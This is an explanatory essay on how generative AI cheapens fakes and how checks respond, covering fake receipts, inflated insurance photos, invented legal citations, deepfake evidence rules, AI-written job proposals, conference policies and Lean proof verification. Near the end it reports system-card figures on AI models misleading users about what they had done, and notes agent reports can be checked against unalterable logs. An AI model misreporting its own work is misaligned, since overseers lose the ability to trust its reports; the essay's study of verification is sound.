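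AppZen caught 1,471 AI-made receipts in the 14 months to mid-May 2026, according to TechFinitive's *Real vs fake receipts*. They came from 745 employees at 174 companies, who claimed $148,143 in total. The averages were about $101 per receipt, two receipts per employee and $850 per company.

AI's share of the fakes AppZen flagged rose from about 14% in September 2025, according to a figure ICAEW quotes, to 70.8% by the end of that period. Some of the rise may be due to the software getting better at recognising AI images. The rise also doesn't show that total fraud increased, because the earlier fakes came from templates, and some of the people who used those have probably switched to AI.

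People admit to making far more fake receipts than AppZen catches. Emburse, another expenses software company, surveyed 2,000 business professionals in the United States and Britain, and 34% said they had used AI to make a fake receipt. Among Americans the figure was 40% (O'Bannon, 2026, *Report Suggests 40% of Workers Have Used AI to Make Fake Expense Receipts*). According to PYMNTS, 19% invented a purchase, 15% inflated a real one and 6% recreated a receipt they had lost. These add up to 40%, so they are probably shares of all the American respondents. Those who recreated lost receipts may have claimed only money they were owed.

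If the 174 companies in AppZen's count had an average of 1,000 employees, the people it caught would be about 0.4% of their staff. AppZen may miss most fakes, or Emburse's respondents may be unusual. Expense fraud was also common before AI made it easier. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which 24% of employees admitted to expense fraud.

AppZen and Emburse both gain business when employers worry about fake receipts. Their figures are good evidence that AI has become a common way to make a fake receipt, but weak evidence about how much money employers lose.

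### When a check pays for itself

An AI-made receipt costs an employee almost nothing apart from the risk of punishment. Whether a check is worth its price to the employer depends on how common fakes are:

Break-even share of fakes = cost of one check ÷ (share of fakes caught × money saved per fake)

The table assumes that each check catches 90% of fakes and that a clerk earns $15 an hour. The $101 comes from AppZen's count, and the other amounts are illustrative.

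| Check | Cost | Money saved per fake | Pays if fakes are at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software matches a receipt to card records | $0.01 | $101 | 1 in 9,090 |
| A clerk spends five minutes on a receipt | $1.25 | $101 | 1 in 73 |
| An adjuster visits a damaged car | $150 | $2,000 | 1 in 12 |
| An adjuster visits a damaged house | $150 | $20,000 | 1 in 120 |

It therefore makes sense to examine large claims closely and approve small ones automatically, but only until employees learn the limit. AppZen's co-founder told Treasury News Network that people deliberately keep AI-made receipts below it.

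Random checks make faking small receipts riskier. Suppose an employer examines 1% of them and always recognises a fake, and that getting caught would cost an employee $10,000 in lost pay. An employee who submits a fake $101 receipt then faces an expected loss of $100, which roughly cancels the gain. Averaged over all the receipts submitted, the clerk's time costs only about one cent each. Most of the sampled receipts will be genuine, so the checks may not recover their cost directly. They save money by discouraging fraud, which requires employees to know about them.

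The clerk can use those five minutes to compare the receipt with the company card record, which shows the merchant, date and amount. An invented purchase has no entry, an inflated one has an entry for a smaller amount, and a recreated receipt for a real meal matches. An AI-image detector that worked perfectly would flag all three receipts, including the one from an employee who had only lost the original.

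The record can't show whether a dinner was for business, and it doesn't cover cash. If the employee paid with a personal card and sends a screenshot of the statement, that image could be forged too.

### Exaggerated insurance claims

An insurer can't check a dent against a separate record, the way a receipt can be checked against a card record. Debevoise suggests asking for several photographs from different angles and distances, with a reference object in view for scale. Forging a consistent set of pictures is harder than forging one, but the insurer is still judging pictures, and the adjuster can examine the car itself only by visiting.

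Debevoise describes the risk but doesn't count cases. In its examples, someone uses AI to make minor damage look worse in a genuine photograph. The customer, policy and accident in such a claim may all be real, so checking that they exist won't expose the fraud.

An insurer that discovers an exaggerated claim still has to decide what to pay. Many policies become void if the customer lies, but intent can be hard to prove, and a wrongly accused customer may sue. Insurers therefore often pay the undisputed amount and refuse the rest.

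That protects honest customers but gives dishonest ones little reason to stop. Suppose someone with $1,000 of damage claims $3,000. If the insurer pays the $1,000 even after catching the lie, the claimant does no worse than by telling the truth, unless someone prosecutes. If the insurer refuses the whole claim, exaggerating pays on average only if the chance of getting caught is below two-thirds.

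Insurers use past claims to estimate how much to set aside for future ones, and Debevoise warns that a growing number of undetected inflated claims could make those estimates less accurate.

### Invented cases that anyone can look up

A legal citation is much easier to check than a dent in an insurance claim, because it refers to a decision that a court is supposed to have published. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for checking citations. Yet invented cases have kept reaching judges since 2023, when a judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up.

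The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material:

| Date | Cases in the database |
|---|---|
| Late December 2025 | 712 |
| Early May 2026 | 1,398 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 |

The December count comes from Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), the May count from Charlotin's page and the October count from Vaquill (2026). The latest count is from *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

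New cases seem to be getting rarer. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools.

The fall is probably a little smaller than it looks, because some cases are added late. The database has grown by 1,622 since December, but the four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, so Charlotin must have added more than 200 older cases in that time. The counts for recent quarters will probably grow too. Even so, 117 cases in 54 days is a rate of about 200 a quarter, and it would take a very large number of late additions to erase the fall.

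Hicks says most of the cases involve people representing themselves. Many of them probably believed the precedents they cited were real, like the owners who trusted a chatbot's history of their paintings. But professionals make the same mistake. In November 2026 a blog post, *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026), quoted a *Guardian* report that a senior British prosecutor had cited an imaginary case to the High Court, apparently after an internet search returned an AI-written answer. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, by the barrister Matthew Lee (2026), listed 100 suspected and confirmed British cases by late October.

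Some judges and arbitrators have relied on invented cases. Charlotin's database lists both a prosecutor and a judge as having done so in *Payne v. State*. The Supreme Court of Georgia cancelled the trial court's order in May 2026 and sent the case back. A court in Québec annulled an arbitrator's award for the same reason. Each reader of a professional's document can assume that somebody has already checked the citations, and so may not check them again.

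Specialist software can add to that false confidence. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research that found invented or wrong material in 17% to 33% of answers from legal research tools that search real documents before they reply. Several entries in Charlotin's database name such tools.

At a minute per citation, checking a brief with 20 citations would take 20 minutes. A lawyer who skips this risks a fine, and fines of $1,000 to $2,500 were common among American lawyers in the database's entries for spring 2026. The check is quick and very reliable, but it stops an invented case only if someone does it. UNC Law Library describes one state's new rule that makes filers responsible for verifying that their authorities exist.

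Looking up a citation also doesn't show whether the lawyer described the case correctly. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts a Delaware dispute, *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which a lawyer admitted using AI to revise a brief without checking the citations. The corrected brief dropped the quotation marks around invented quotations but kept the false descriptions of the cases, and someone had to read the decisions to notice the errors.

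### Fabricated recordings

Courts have no comparable library for looking up a video. In a California housing dispute, *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, the plaintiffs submitted a video of a supposed witness. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that the voice was flat, the face was blurred and the expressions kept repeating. She concluded that AI had produced the video and threw out the case in September 2025.

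A better fake would probably have passed that inspection. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a federal case in Texas in which a confidential informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material convincing enough to get someone indicted. The government later dropped the case without explaining why on the public docket, and the fabrication came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstructing justice. Nobody has established that the informant used AI, and the public record doesn't show how anyone discovered the fabrication.

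Known cases of deepfake evidence in court are still rare. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, surveyed federal judges in January 2026. Of the 931 who replied, 15 said that someone in their court had challenged a recording or photograph as a deepfake, and most of those had seen it only once. The survey counts challenges, so it misses fakes that nobody questioned and includes genuine items that someone wrongly called fake. It also leaves out state courts, which handle most family disputes. Brinsa reports that a Virginia judge has described such disputes as a hotbed for fabricated images.

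### The proposed American rules

Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party offering a recording needs only enough evidence that a jury could find it genuine. Testimony from a witness that it shows what happened is usually enough. Three legal scholars argue that the rules assume people can tell genuine media from synthetic (abstract in *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion*, Legal Theory Blog, 2026). Controlled tests give little support to that assumption.

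The judiciary's advisory committee on evidence has drafted a stricter procedure, Rule 901(c). A party who calls an item an AI fake would have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to conclude that it is one. The party offering the item would then have to persuade the judge that it is more likely authentic than not. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that a witness's word would not ordinarily be enough at that point, because a good fake can fool the witness too.

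The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, has suggested eight kinds of fact that could support a challenge. They include odd timestamps, a missing original file, gaps in the record of who held the evidence, and independent evidence that contradicts it. Brinsa points out that at most two of the eight concern anything a person could see or hear in the recording. This favours whoever has the file's history, and that may be a phone company or platform rather than either side in the case.

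A detector's flag would be a poor substitute for such facts, because most flags are wrong when fakes are rare. Fakes are probably more common among disputed recordings, but nobody knows by how much.

Requiring evidence from anyone who alleges a deepfake could harm people who are right but can't afford an expert, though most judges don't seem to expect expert evidence. In survey results published by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), 679 judges who had never handled a deepfake challenge described what they would ask for. About 42% wanted some minimal evidence, such as a sworn statement, 35% wanted a reasoned argument and only 3% wanted expert evidence.

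In May 2026 the committee decided that the problem was too rare to justify changing Rule 901 yet. It has kept the draft ready because technology moves faster than rule-making. OpenAI's policy counsel told the committee at its October meeting that she doubted there would be a scientific method for detecting AI images. Nonetheless, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" their work on AI rules.

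That work includes a separate proposal, Rule 707, for evidence that openly comes from AI, such as a program's comparison of two paintings. Anyone offering such a result without an expert witness would have to show that it meets the standards for expert testimony. The committee's latest draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reached its result, but it would make exceptions for other proof, such as convincing validation tests. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) puts the rule more than three years away at the earliest.

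### Calling genuine evidence fake

The draft Rule 901(c) also makes it harder to benefit from dismissing genuine evidence as fake, a benefit known as the liar's dividend. A bare denial is easy to make, and guilty people have almost as much reason to make one as innocent people. Suppose a listener thinks a leaked recording is 90% likely to be genuine. If politicians deny every fake recording and 80% of genuine ones, a denial should lower the listener's estimate only to 88%.

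*The Liar's Dividend*, by Schiff, Schiff and Bueno in the *American Political Science Review*, reports five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real political scandals and then read invented responses from the politicians. When participants read about the scandal as text, falsely calling the story misinformation raised support for the politician more than an apology or silence did. It was largely ineffective when they saw video. The experiments took place before convincing AI video was widely available, so video may offer less protection against false denials now.

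Lawyers tried the same tactic before generative AI was common. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a federal court in New York overturned a judgment for the defence because the defence lawyer had told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), an appeals court upheld a judge's decision to exclude a demonstration of how easily someone can fake a text message, because nothing connected it to the messages in that case.

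Canadian judges have taken a similar approach to deepfake claims. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, by the lawyer Kyla Lee (2026), describes *R. v. Medow*, a 2025 Ontario case in which someone claimed that police body-camera footage had been altered. The court accepted that deepfake technology exists and is improving, but rejected the claim because no evidence supported it. Under the Council's guidance, judges should neither accept such claims just because the technology exists nor dismiss them without considering them.

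No judge makes politicians show evidence before they speak to voters. A court can also wait for a forensic analysis, while the public often makes up its mind before one is finished. On social media, "within 20 minutes, the whole ballgame's basically over," says the forensics expert Hany Farid, according to PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026). He was talking about fakes, but the time an analysis takes also helps a politician who wants people to doubt a genuine recording until they lose interest.

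## Market studies: written work as evidence of ability and effort

When a cover letter deals with the details of a job, employers read it partly as evidence that the applicant understood the job and cared enough to spend time on it. A letter that software wrote in two seconds isn't evidence of understanding or effort, though every statement in it may be true. That makes it harder to call false than an expense receipt for a meal nobody ate.

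The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how costly signals of this kind can work. Suppose employers pay $200 for a job to someone they believe is able and $100 to anyone else. Writing a letter tailored to the job takes an able applicant $30 worth of time and a less able one, who has to look up half the terms, $120 worth.

| Applicant | Cost of the letter | Pay minus cost, with the letter | Pay without the letter |
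|---|---|---|---|
| Able | $30 | $170 | $100 |
| Less able | $120 | $80 | $100 |

Only able applicants write the letter, so employers can rely on it even if it contains no new information. This lasts only while writing the letter would cost a less able applicant more than the extra $100 they would earn from it.

If AI then cuts the cost of a tailored letter to $1 for everyone, all the applicants send one. Employers can no longer tell able applicants from less able ones, so they pay everyone the average. If half the applicants are able, the average is $150, and each applicant keeps $149 after paying for the letter. An able applicant loses $21 and a less able one gains $49. Together they are $28 better off, because they now spend $2 on letters instead of $30. In this simple version, losing the signal saves effort overall. It does harm if employers start hiring the wrong people, and only data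 from a real market can show how often they do.

### What a tailored letter was worth

On Freelancer.com, people compete for short jobs, such as building a website, by sending a price and a brief written proposal. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies about 2.7 million applications for 61,000 coding jobs posted there between January 2021 and July 2024. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and in April 2023 the site gave some paying members a button that writes the proposal for them. Employers can't see who has used the button.

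To measure tailoring, the researchers had a language model score proposals on nine criteria, such as whether the applicant had clearly read the job description. The five criteria about tailoring counted double, and proposals that workers had copied almost word for word from their other applications got zero on those five. The model's scores matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' scores matched each other.

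Click records showed how long applicants took between opening a job description and applying. Before ChatGPT, the average was about a minute and a half. Even so, the same worker wrote better-tailored proposals when they spent longer, and workers who had spent longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. A few minutes of effort was apparently enough to provide a useful signal.

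Before ChatGPT, tailoring a proposal better by one standard deviation improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the price by $25.67, when the average price was about $149. By the spring and summer of 2024, it helped only as much as a $14.85 cut. Proposals written with the button scored 11.9 out of 18 on average, compared with 5.2 before ChatGPT. Among hired workers, tailoring no longer predicted a five-star result. Time spent on the proposal still did, but employers can't see that, and among proposals written with the button, the ones that took longer were less well tailored.

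These comparisons show that tailoring lost much of its value to employers, but they don't show how this affected hiring. Other things also changed between the two periods, such as the number of applications per job, which rose from 29 to 63. To isolate the effect of losing the signal, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market using data from before ChatGPT. They then simulated the same market without written proposals, so that employers could judge applicants only by price and a few visible facts, such as reputation and country.

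| Outcome | Change when proposals disappear |
|---|---|
| Hiring of the ablest fifth of workers | −19% |
| Hiring of the least able fifth | +14% |
| Average pay | −5% |
| Total benefit to workers | −4% |
| Total benefit to employers | up by less than 1% |

More able workers tended to have higher costs for doing a job, so they couldn't make up for the lost signal by charging less than others. The visible facts explained only about 3% of the variation in ability, so they were little help. Employers were roughly as well off as before because they got less able workers at lower prices.

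Proposals are worthless in the simulation, but tailoring still had some value in the real market of 2024. The researchers also inferred workers' ability from their prices and effort rather than measuring it with a test. The 19% is therefore an estimate of what would happen if the signal vanished and nothing replaced it.

### When the site added a writing tool

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2026) looked more closely at the launch of the button. They used 5.8 million applications for web-programming and internet-marketing jobs between January and September 2023, and measured tailoring by how closely a letter's distinctive words matched those in the job description.

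Only members on the more expensive plans could use the tool, so the team compared changes in their letters with changes in other workers' letters. Access raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations on average, and using the tool raised it by 1.31. Workers who had written the least tailored letters improved the most, which makes tailoring less useful for telling workers apart. The comparison isolates the tool's effect on the letters if the effect of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released a month earlier, had already stabilized. The evidence that access increased callbacks, meaning private messages from employers, is weaker. The estimated increase was 5%, but it did not hold up when the team relaxed its assumptions.

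Across all the applications in these two job categories, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52% after the launch, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. These comparisons over time have no control group, because all employers were receiving the new letters. The spread of ChatGPT may therefore explain part of the drop, although it came in the first month after the launch. Employers who had hired on the site before discounted tailoring more than those who hadn't.

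The link between letters and callbacks weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for the others. Some of the others were probably written with ChatGPT, but workers who wrote their own letters also seem to have got less credit for them.

This can happen without anyone lying, since the site itself offered the tool and a worker could use it to describe real experience accurately. Even with a perfect AI-text detector, an employer would learn only how the applicant wrote the letter, not whether they could build the website.

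Employers turned instead to evidence that a chatbot couldn't write for the applicant. The link between callbacks and a worker's reputation score, which the site calculates from past reviews, grew 22% stronger. Checking the score is a record look-up, since the site keeps the reviews. But Galdin and Silbert's results suggest that reputation is a poor substitute for the lost signal. It also doesn't help newcomers, and 71% of workers in their pre-ChatGPT sample had never won a job on the site.

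Cui and colleagues found no change in pay or in the share of jobs that employers filled and workers completed. This is consistent with the simulated losses because the study covers only five months after the launch, when letters still carried some information. Employers could also rely on reviews of workers, which school leavers looking for a first job don't have.

In *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, an article from Tuck, her business school, Galdin suggests live conversations, live tests, or hiring someone for the first tenth of a job before offering the rest. Winning bids in the later period averaged $108, so one such trial would cost about $11, and trying out all 63 applicants would cost about $680. The employer still needs a cheap way to draw up a shortlist, which the letter used to provide.

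### Papers their authors may not understand

Universities also treat written work as evidence of what its author knows. Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026), in *AI and the Market for Signals*, cite a field experiment at a British university in which examiners missed 94% of AI-written exam answers. Those answers scored half a grade boundary higher than real students' work. Cetemen and Ozdenoren also note that the accountancy body ACCA began moving its remote exams to test centres in March 2026.

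Scientific publishing relied on a similar signal. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (Ma, 2026) argues that the expertise and labour needed to write a plausible paper once filtered out a good deal of unreliable work. AI has weakened this filter without making papers comparably easier to check. An author writes a paper once, but every reviewer has to work out afresh which evidence supports which claim.

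Ma proposes that authors publish each paper with a "blueprint" that links every claim to its evidence and assumptions, so that reviewers can check one piece at a time. This could make honest papers easier to check, but it probably wouldn't restore the old filter, because an AI system that can write a plausible paper can presumably write a plausible blueprint.

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, is trying to test authors' understanding directly. Its organisers write in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important open problems without understanding the problems or why they matter. The proof in such a paper may well be correct, but its author couldn't answer questions about it at the conference.

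Submissions have also risen sharply. For 2027, STOC's organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 papers, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years, and its public list showed 1,665. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, received 12,000 submissions for 2025, 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027.

The new rules in STOC's *Call for Papers* limit each author to five papers and require every submission to be public and carry its authors' names. Authors may use AI but must disclose any substantial use. They must also send a 20 to 30 minute video explaining the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a listed author to appear in the video and give the talk personally, and allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone. A paper without a video counts as withdrawn, so the final count of submissions may be below 1,665.

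The video fits Spence's condition fairly well. Someone who understands a proof can record an explanation in an afternoon, while someone who doesn't may need weeks of study first. The checkers' workload is also manageable. Watching every video once would take about 700 hours, or seven hours for each of the committee's 99 members, and reviewers can skip the ones they don't need. But a recording is weaker evidence than a live challenge, because an author can rehearse an explanation that an AI system wrote. An expert's questions would be harder to prepare for.

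A limit of five papers per author restrains prolific authors but doesn't limit how many people submit. Putting names on papers makes authors answerable for them, but it also lets reviewers rely on reputation, as employers on Freelancer.com did, and that could hurt unknown researchers. ICLR has instead addressed the shortage of reviewers by allowing each author to submit only one paper that has no author qualified to review for the conference. About 20% of its 2026 submissions had no such author.

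### When checking stops being worthwhile

The break-even reasoning for checking receipts also applies to written work. In *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, Cao (2026) gives the rule that a check is worthwhile only if its reliability (from 0 to 1) multiplied by the difference in value between good and poor work exceeds its cost. As AI-written work looks more like careful work, checks become less reliable and a proper check takes longer, so checking is worthwhile less often. Cao cites an examination of 300 ICLR 2026 submissions that found invented citations in at least 50, each of which had been reviewed by three to five people who missed them. Each citation was easy to look up, but reviewers had far too many papers to look up every one.

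If evaluators stop checking, careful and careless work earn the same reward, and the people who take more care may give up. That leaves less good work to find, which makes checking even less worthwhile. The opposite happens in Quercioli and Smith's model of banknotes, where more fakes give everyone more reason to check. A cashier who misses a fake note loses its face value, but a reviewer who passes an empty paper usually loses nothing.

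*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models applicants who can prove their ability through written work, which AI can help with, or through harder evidence such as a supervised work trial. In this model, AI can leave people worse off overall even if employers still identify every able applicant, so institutions should not assume that more checking is always better.

In the earlier example, suppose AI cuts the cost of a tailored letter to $20 for able applicants and $40 for less able ones. One letter no longer separates them, because a less able applicant would pay $40 to earn $100 more. But employers could demand three times as much tailored material, such as a letter, a work plan and a sample design. That would cost an able applicant $60 and a less able one $120, which is more than the $100 gain. The able applicant would then spend twice as much as before to prove the same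 thing, even though each piece costs less.

Employers may also spend too much or too little on trials, because they count the gain in accuracy but not the effort they cause or save applicants. More trials can leave employers knowing less about applicants. Able applicants who can prove themselves in a trial need less AI help, so a company that sells such help may profit more by serving less able applicants and helping them blend in with able ones. This result depends on having a single seller. If several companies sell the same tool at cost, written work in the model fully reveals ability again, though applicants may put more effort into it.

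Cetemen and Ozdenoren add that early-career work both builds and displays skill. In their model, workers can buy AI output and submit it as their own. If workers can't resell this output, employers can still work out who is able, but those who buy it do less work and so learn less. Unless AI is very cheap, the most able people work harder than before to stay ahead.

Whether this is good overall depends partly on what the output is worth. Nobody needs student essays for their own sake, so only the AI companies gain when students use AI for coursework. A working website is useful even if AI wrote the code, and every worker can end up better off if AI is cheap enough. Rewarding only work with proof of human authorship would make more sense for coursework than for websites, where it could prevent useful output.

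The Freelancer.com data give only limited support to the prediction that AI makes the ablest workers work harder to stand out. Across all workers, the average time spent on an application fell from 1.47 minutes before ChatGPT to 1.08 minutes in 2024, and workers submitted more than three-quarters of the AI tool's letters within a minute of requesting them. But Cui and colleagues found that people who had written better-tailored letters before the tool's launch spent longer editing its drafts. The same worker was also more likely to win a job when they edited for longer, though they may have taken more trouble over jobs that suited them.

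## Claims made by AI systems: proofs, code and open-ended answers

People can judge an AI system's work by whether it is right, rather than by who or what produced it. Similarly, an employer who can't tell who wrote an application letter can still ask the applicant to build part of a website. For AI work, the equivalent of a fake is an answer that looks right but isn't, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Checking takes almost no effort for some mathematical proofs, but it can take weeks of expert work for a research summary.

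### How a computer checks a proof

A formal proof spells out every step, including those that a proof in a mathematics journal would leave for readers to fill in, so a computer can check each one against the basic rules of logic. Lean is the most popular system for this among mathematicians, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

Lean includes a lot of software that helps people and AI systems find proofs, but nobody has to trust it, because Lean translates each finished proof into a simple language and a small program called the kernel checks the result. The kernel is simple enough that outsiders can write their own version and recheck a proof with it, as *What is the kernel?* explains. A persuasive style doesn't help a dishonest author, because the kernel is meant to reject a false step however plausible it looks.

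On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the cost of that computing at $100 to $1,000. Between a third and about 45% of the results came with Lean code, depending on the count. Three papers without Lean code have since been withdrawn because of a sign error, a kind of mistake that Lean's kernel catches.

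One of the results with Lean code was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, such as dividing a network in two so that as many links as possible cross the divide, probably no fast algorithm can do even slightly better than the standard approximation. The day after the release, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) that the proof had a Lean certificate but that apparently no human had understood it yet. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, called the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". The certificate gave mathematicians good reason to believe the theorem before any of them could explain why it was true.

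### Whether the formal statement says what was meant

A kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement is the one people care about. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog, Xena. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Buzzard's two-line Lean version looks right but omits the word "positive". Lean counts zero as a natural number, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample.

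A slip that makes a formal statement false is fairly harmless, because Lean will not accept a proof of it unless the kernel has a flaw. A slip that makes the statement easier is more dangerous, since Lean may accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, Buzzard found about 38 whose code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers settles a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never said otherwise, so readers would be misled only if they assumed that a paper's Lean code always checks its main theorem.

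Some formal statements take much more work to check than others. Leech and colleagues describe an OpenAI result about the Riemann zeta function whose statement takes nine lines and uses a standard definition from Lean's main library. The classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of a large class of mathematical objects, is at the other extreme. The AI startup Axiom formalised its proof, but the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked them all. He thinks the best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof went through, presumably because a mistake in defining one of the groups would probably have made the theorem false.

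The written proof can also differ from the formal one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, report that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to the argument in its paper. They also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. A person can still check one nine-line statement, and if it is right, the Lean proof establishes the theorem. But someone who studies OpenAI's paper may be learning an argument that no computer has checked.

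The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to mislead. For proofs in this category, it recommends a program called comparator. The person checking the proof writes the statement in a trusted file, someone else supplies the proof, and comparator confirms that it proves exactly that statement without extra assumptions. This prevents the proof's author from quietly substituting an easier statement, though the person checking can still write the wrong one.

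### When the kernel is wrong

Kernels are programs and can have flaws. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a problem about repeatedly halving or tripling numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it because of a programming error, and a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written kernel, accepted it because of an unrelated error. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), Lean's developers had a fix ready one hour after someone reported the flaw.

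A third checker, lean4lean, had the same flaw as the official kernel because its developer had copied that part of the design. Rechecking a proof with it would have added no protection against this error. Nanoda added some protection because a false proof then needed two separate flaws to pass, and Nanoda's developer had already fixed one of them.

AI systems are good at finding such flaws, but they can also help remove them. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean now comes with four extra kernels. Claude wrote one of them under heavy human supervision, along with a proof that the kernel accepts no contradictions if ordinary set theory has none. The compiler that turns this kernel into a program could still contain errors, so a colleague used AI to produce a version in another programming language, which uses a different compiler.

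### Whether anyone understands the proof

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture had a smoother reception than the Unique Games Conjecture. It implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the startup's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day and that the proof passed Lean's check.

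Four researchers who had proved a special case in August then read the full proof and wrote a shorter exposition for experts. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, gave the Lean certificate and these readers as his two reasons for believing a proof he hadn't yet understood. Lean's checker is very unlikely to accept a proof with a bad step, and experts are likely to notice if the formal statement isn't the conjecture they have spent years on.

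Experts can also correct false accounts of what a theorem means. Another computer scientist told 137,000 followers that the proof had killed "the dream of quantum supremacy". Aaronson replied that the proof rules out only one kind of quantum speed-up, which he had already conjectured didn't exist. He added that it does not affect the best-known quantum algorithm for factoring numbers.

In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes results that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He says he doesn't know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. Few people meet that standard for most of the mathematics they use, but it matters more for someone who wants to extend a proof or, under the new conference rules, explain it on video.

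### Code that passes its tests

Programmers usually check code by running it on examples with known answers. This catches an error only if someone thought to include an example that triggers it. A program that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year passes tests for 2023, 2024 and 2028 but fails for 2100, which isn't a leap year.

Tests also miss much of what makes code usable. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), the AI evaluation organisation METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from large open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' tests on 38% of the tasks. METR also reviewed the work by hand and found none of it ready to use, often because documentation or new tests were missing. Fixing code that had passed would have taken 20 to 30 minutes on average, about a third of the time an experienced developer needed for the whole task.

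The sample was small, and the pass rate is out of date because AI systems have become much better at programming since early 2025. But improvements in the model don't increase what a test covers.

A formal proof can cover every possible input, as long as someone states what the program should do. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how the head of Anthropic's coding tool had a model translate some of the company's software into formal languages. A couple of short prompts produced 16 sets of fixes for real bugs. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification services, point out that the fixes don't show the software is now correct. The proofs apply to the model's formal description of the code, and that description can be wrong in the same way as Buzzard's version of Fermat's Last Theorem. If the specification for the leap-year program defined a leap year as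 any year divisible by four, a program could be proved to meet it and still get some years wrong.

### Summaries, advice and an agent's account of its work

Most requests to an AI system come with no formal statement or test to check the answer against. For example, a reader can judge a summary's style in a minute, but checking its accuracy requires opening the sources, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary.

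For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists in 18 countries assess about 3,000 answers that four popular assistants had given to questions about the news. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sources were missing, misleading or wrong in 31%, and 20% had major accuracy problems.

AI agents carry out tasks and report on their own work. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) estimates that, in ordinary conversations, the older model o3 misled users in 4.8% of its responses, for instance about what it had done, and GPT-5 did so in 2.1%. OpenAI found these cases partly by reading the models' written reasoning, which most users can't do.

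Both sets of figures are more than a year old, and companies have replaced the models they describe. Current rates may be lower, but people now give AI systems much longer tasks, and a long report contains more claims that could be wrong.

A company can check an agent's report more easily by comparing it with a log that the agent can't change. This is a record look-up, like matching a receipt to the card records. If the agent writes that it ran all the tests, the log shows whether it did, but not whether they were the right tests or whether the agent's advice about the results was good.

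### One AI system checking another

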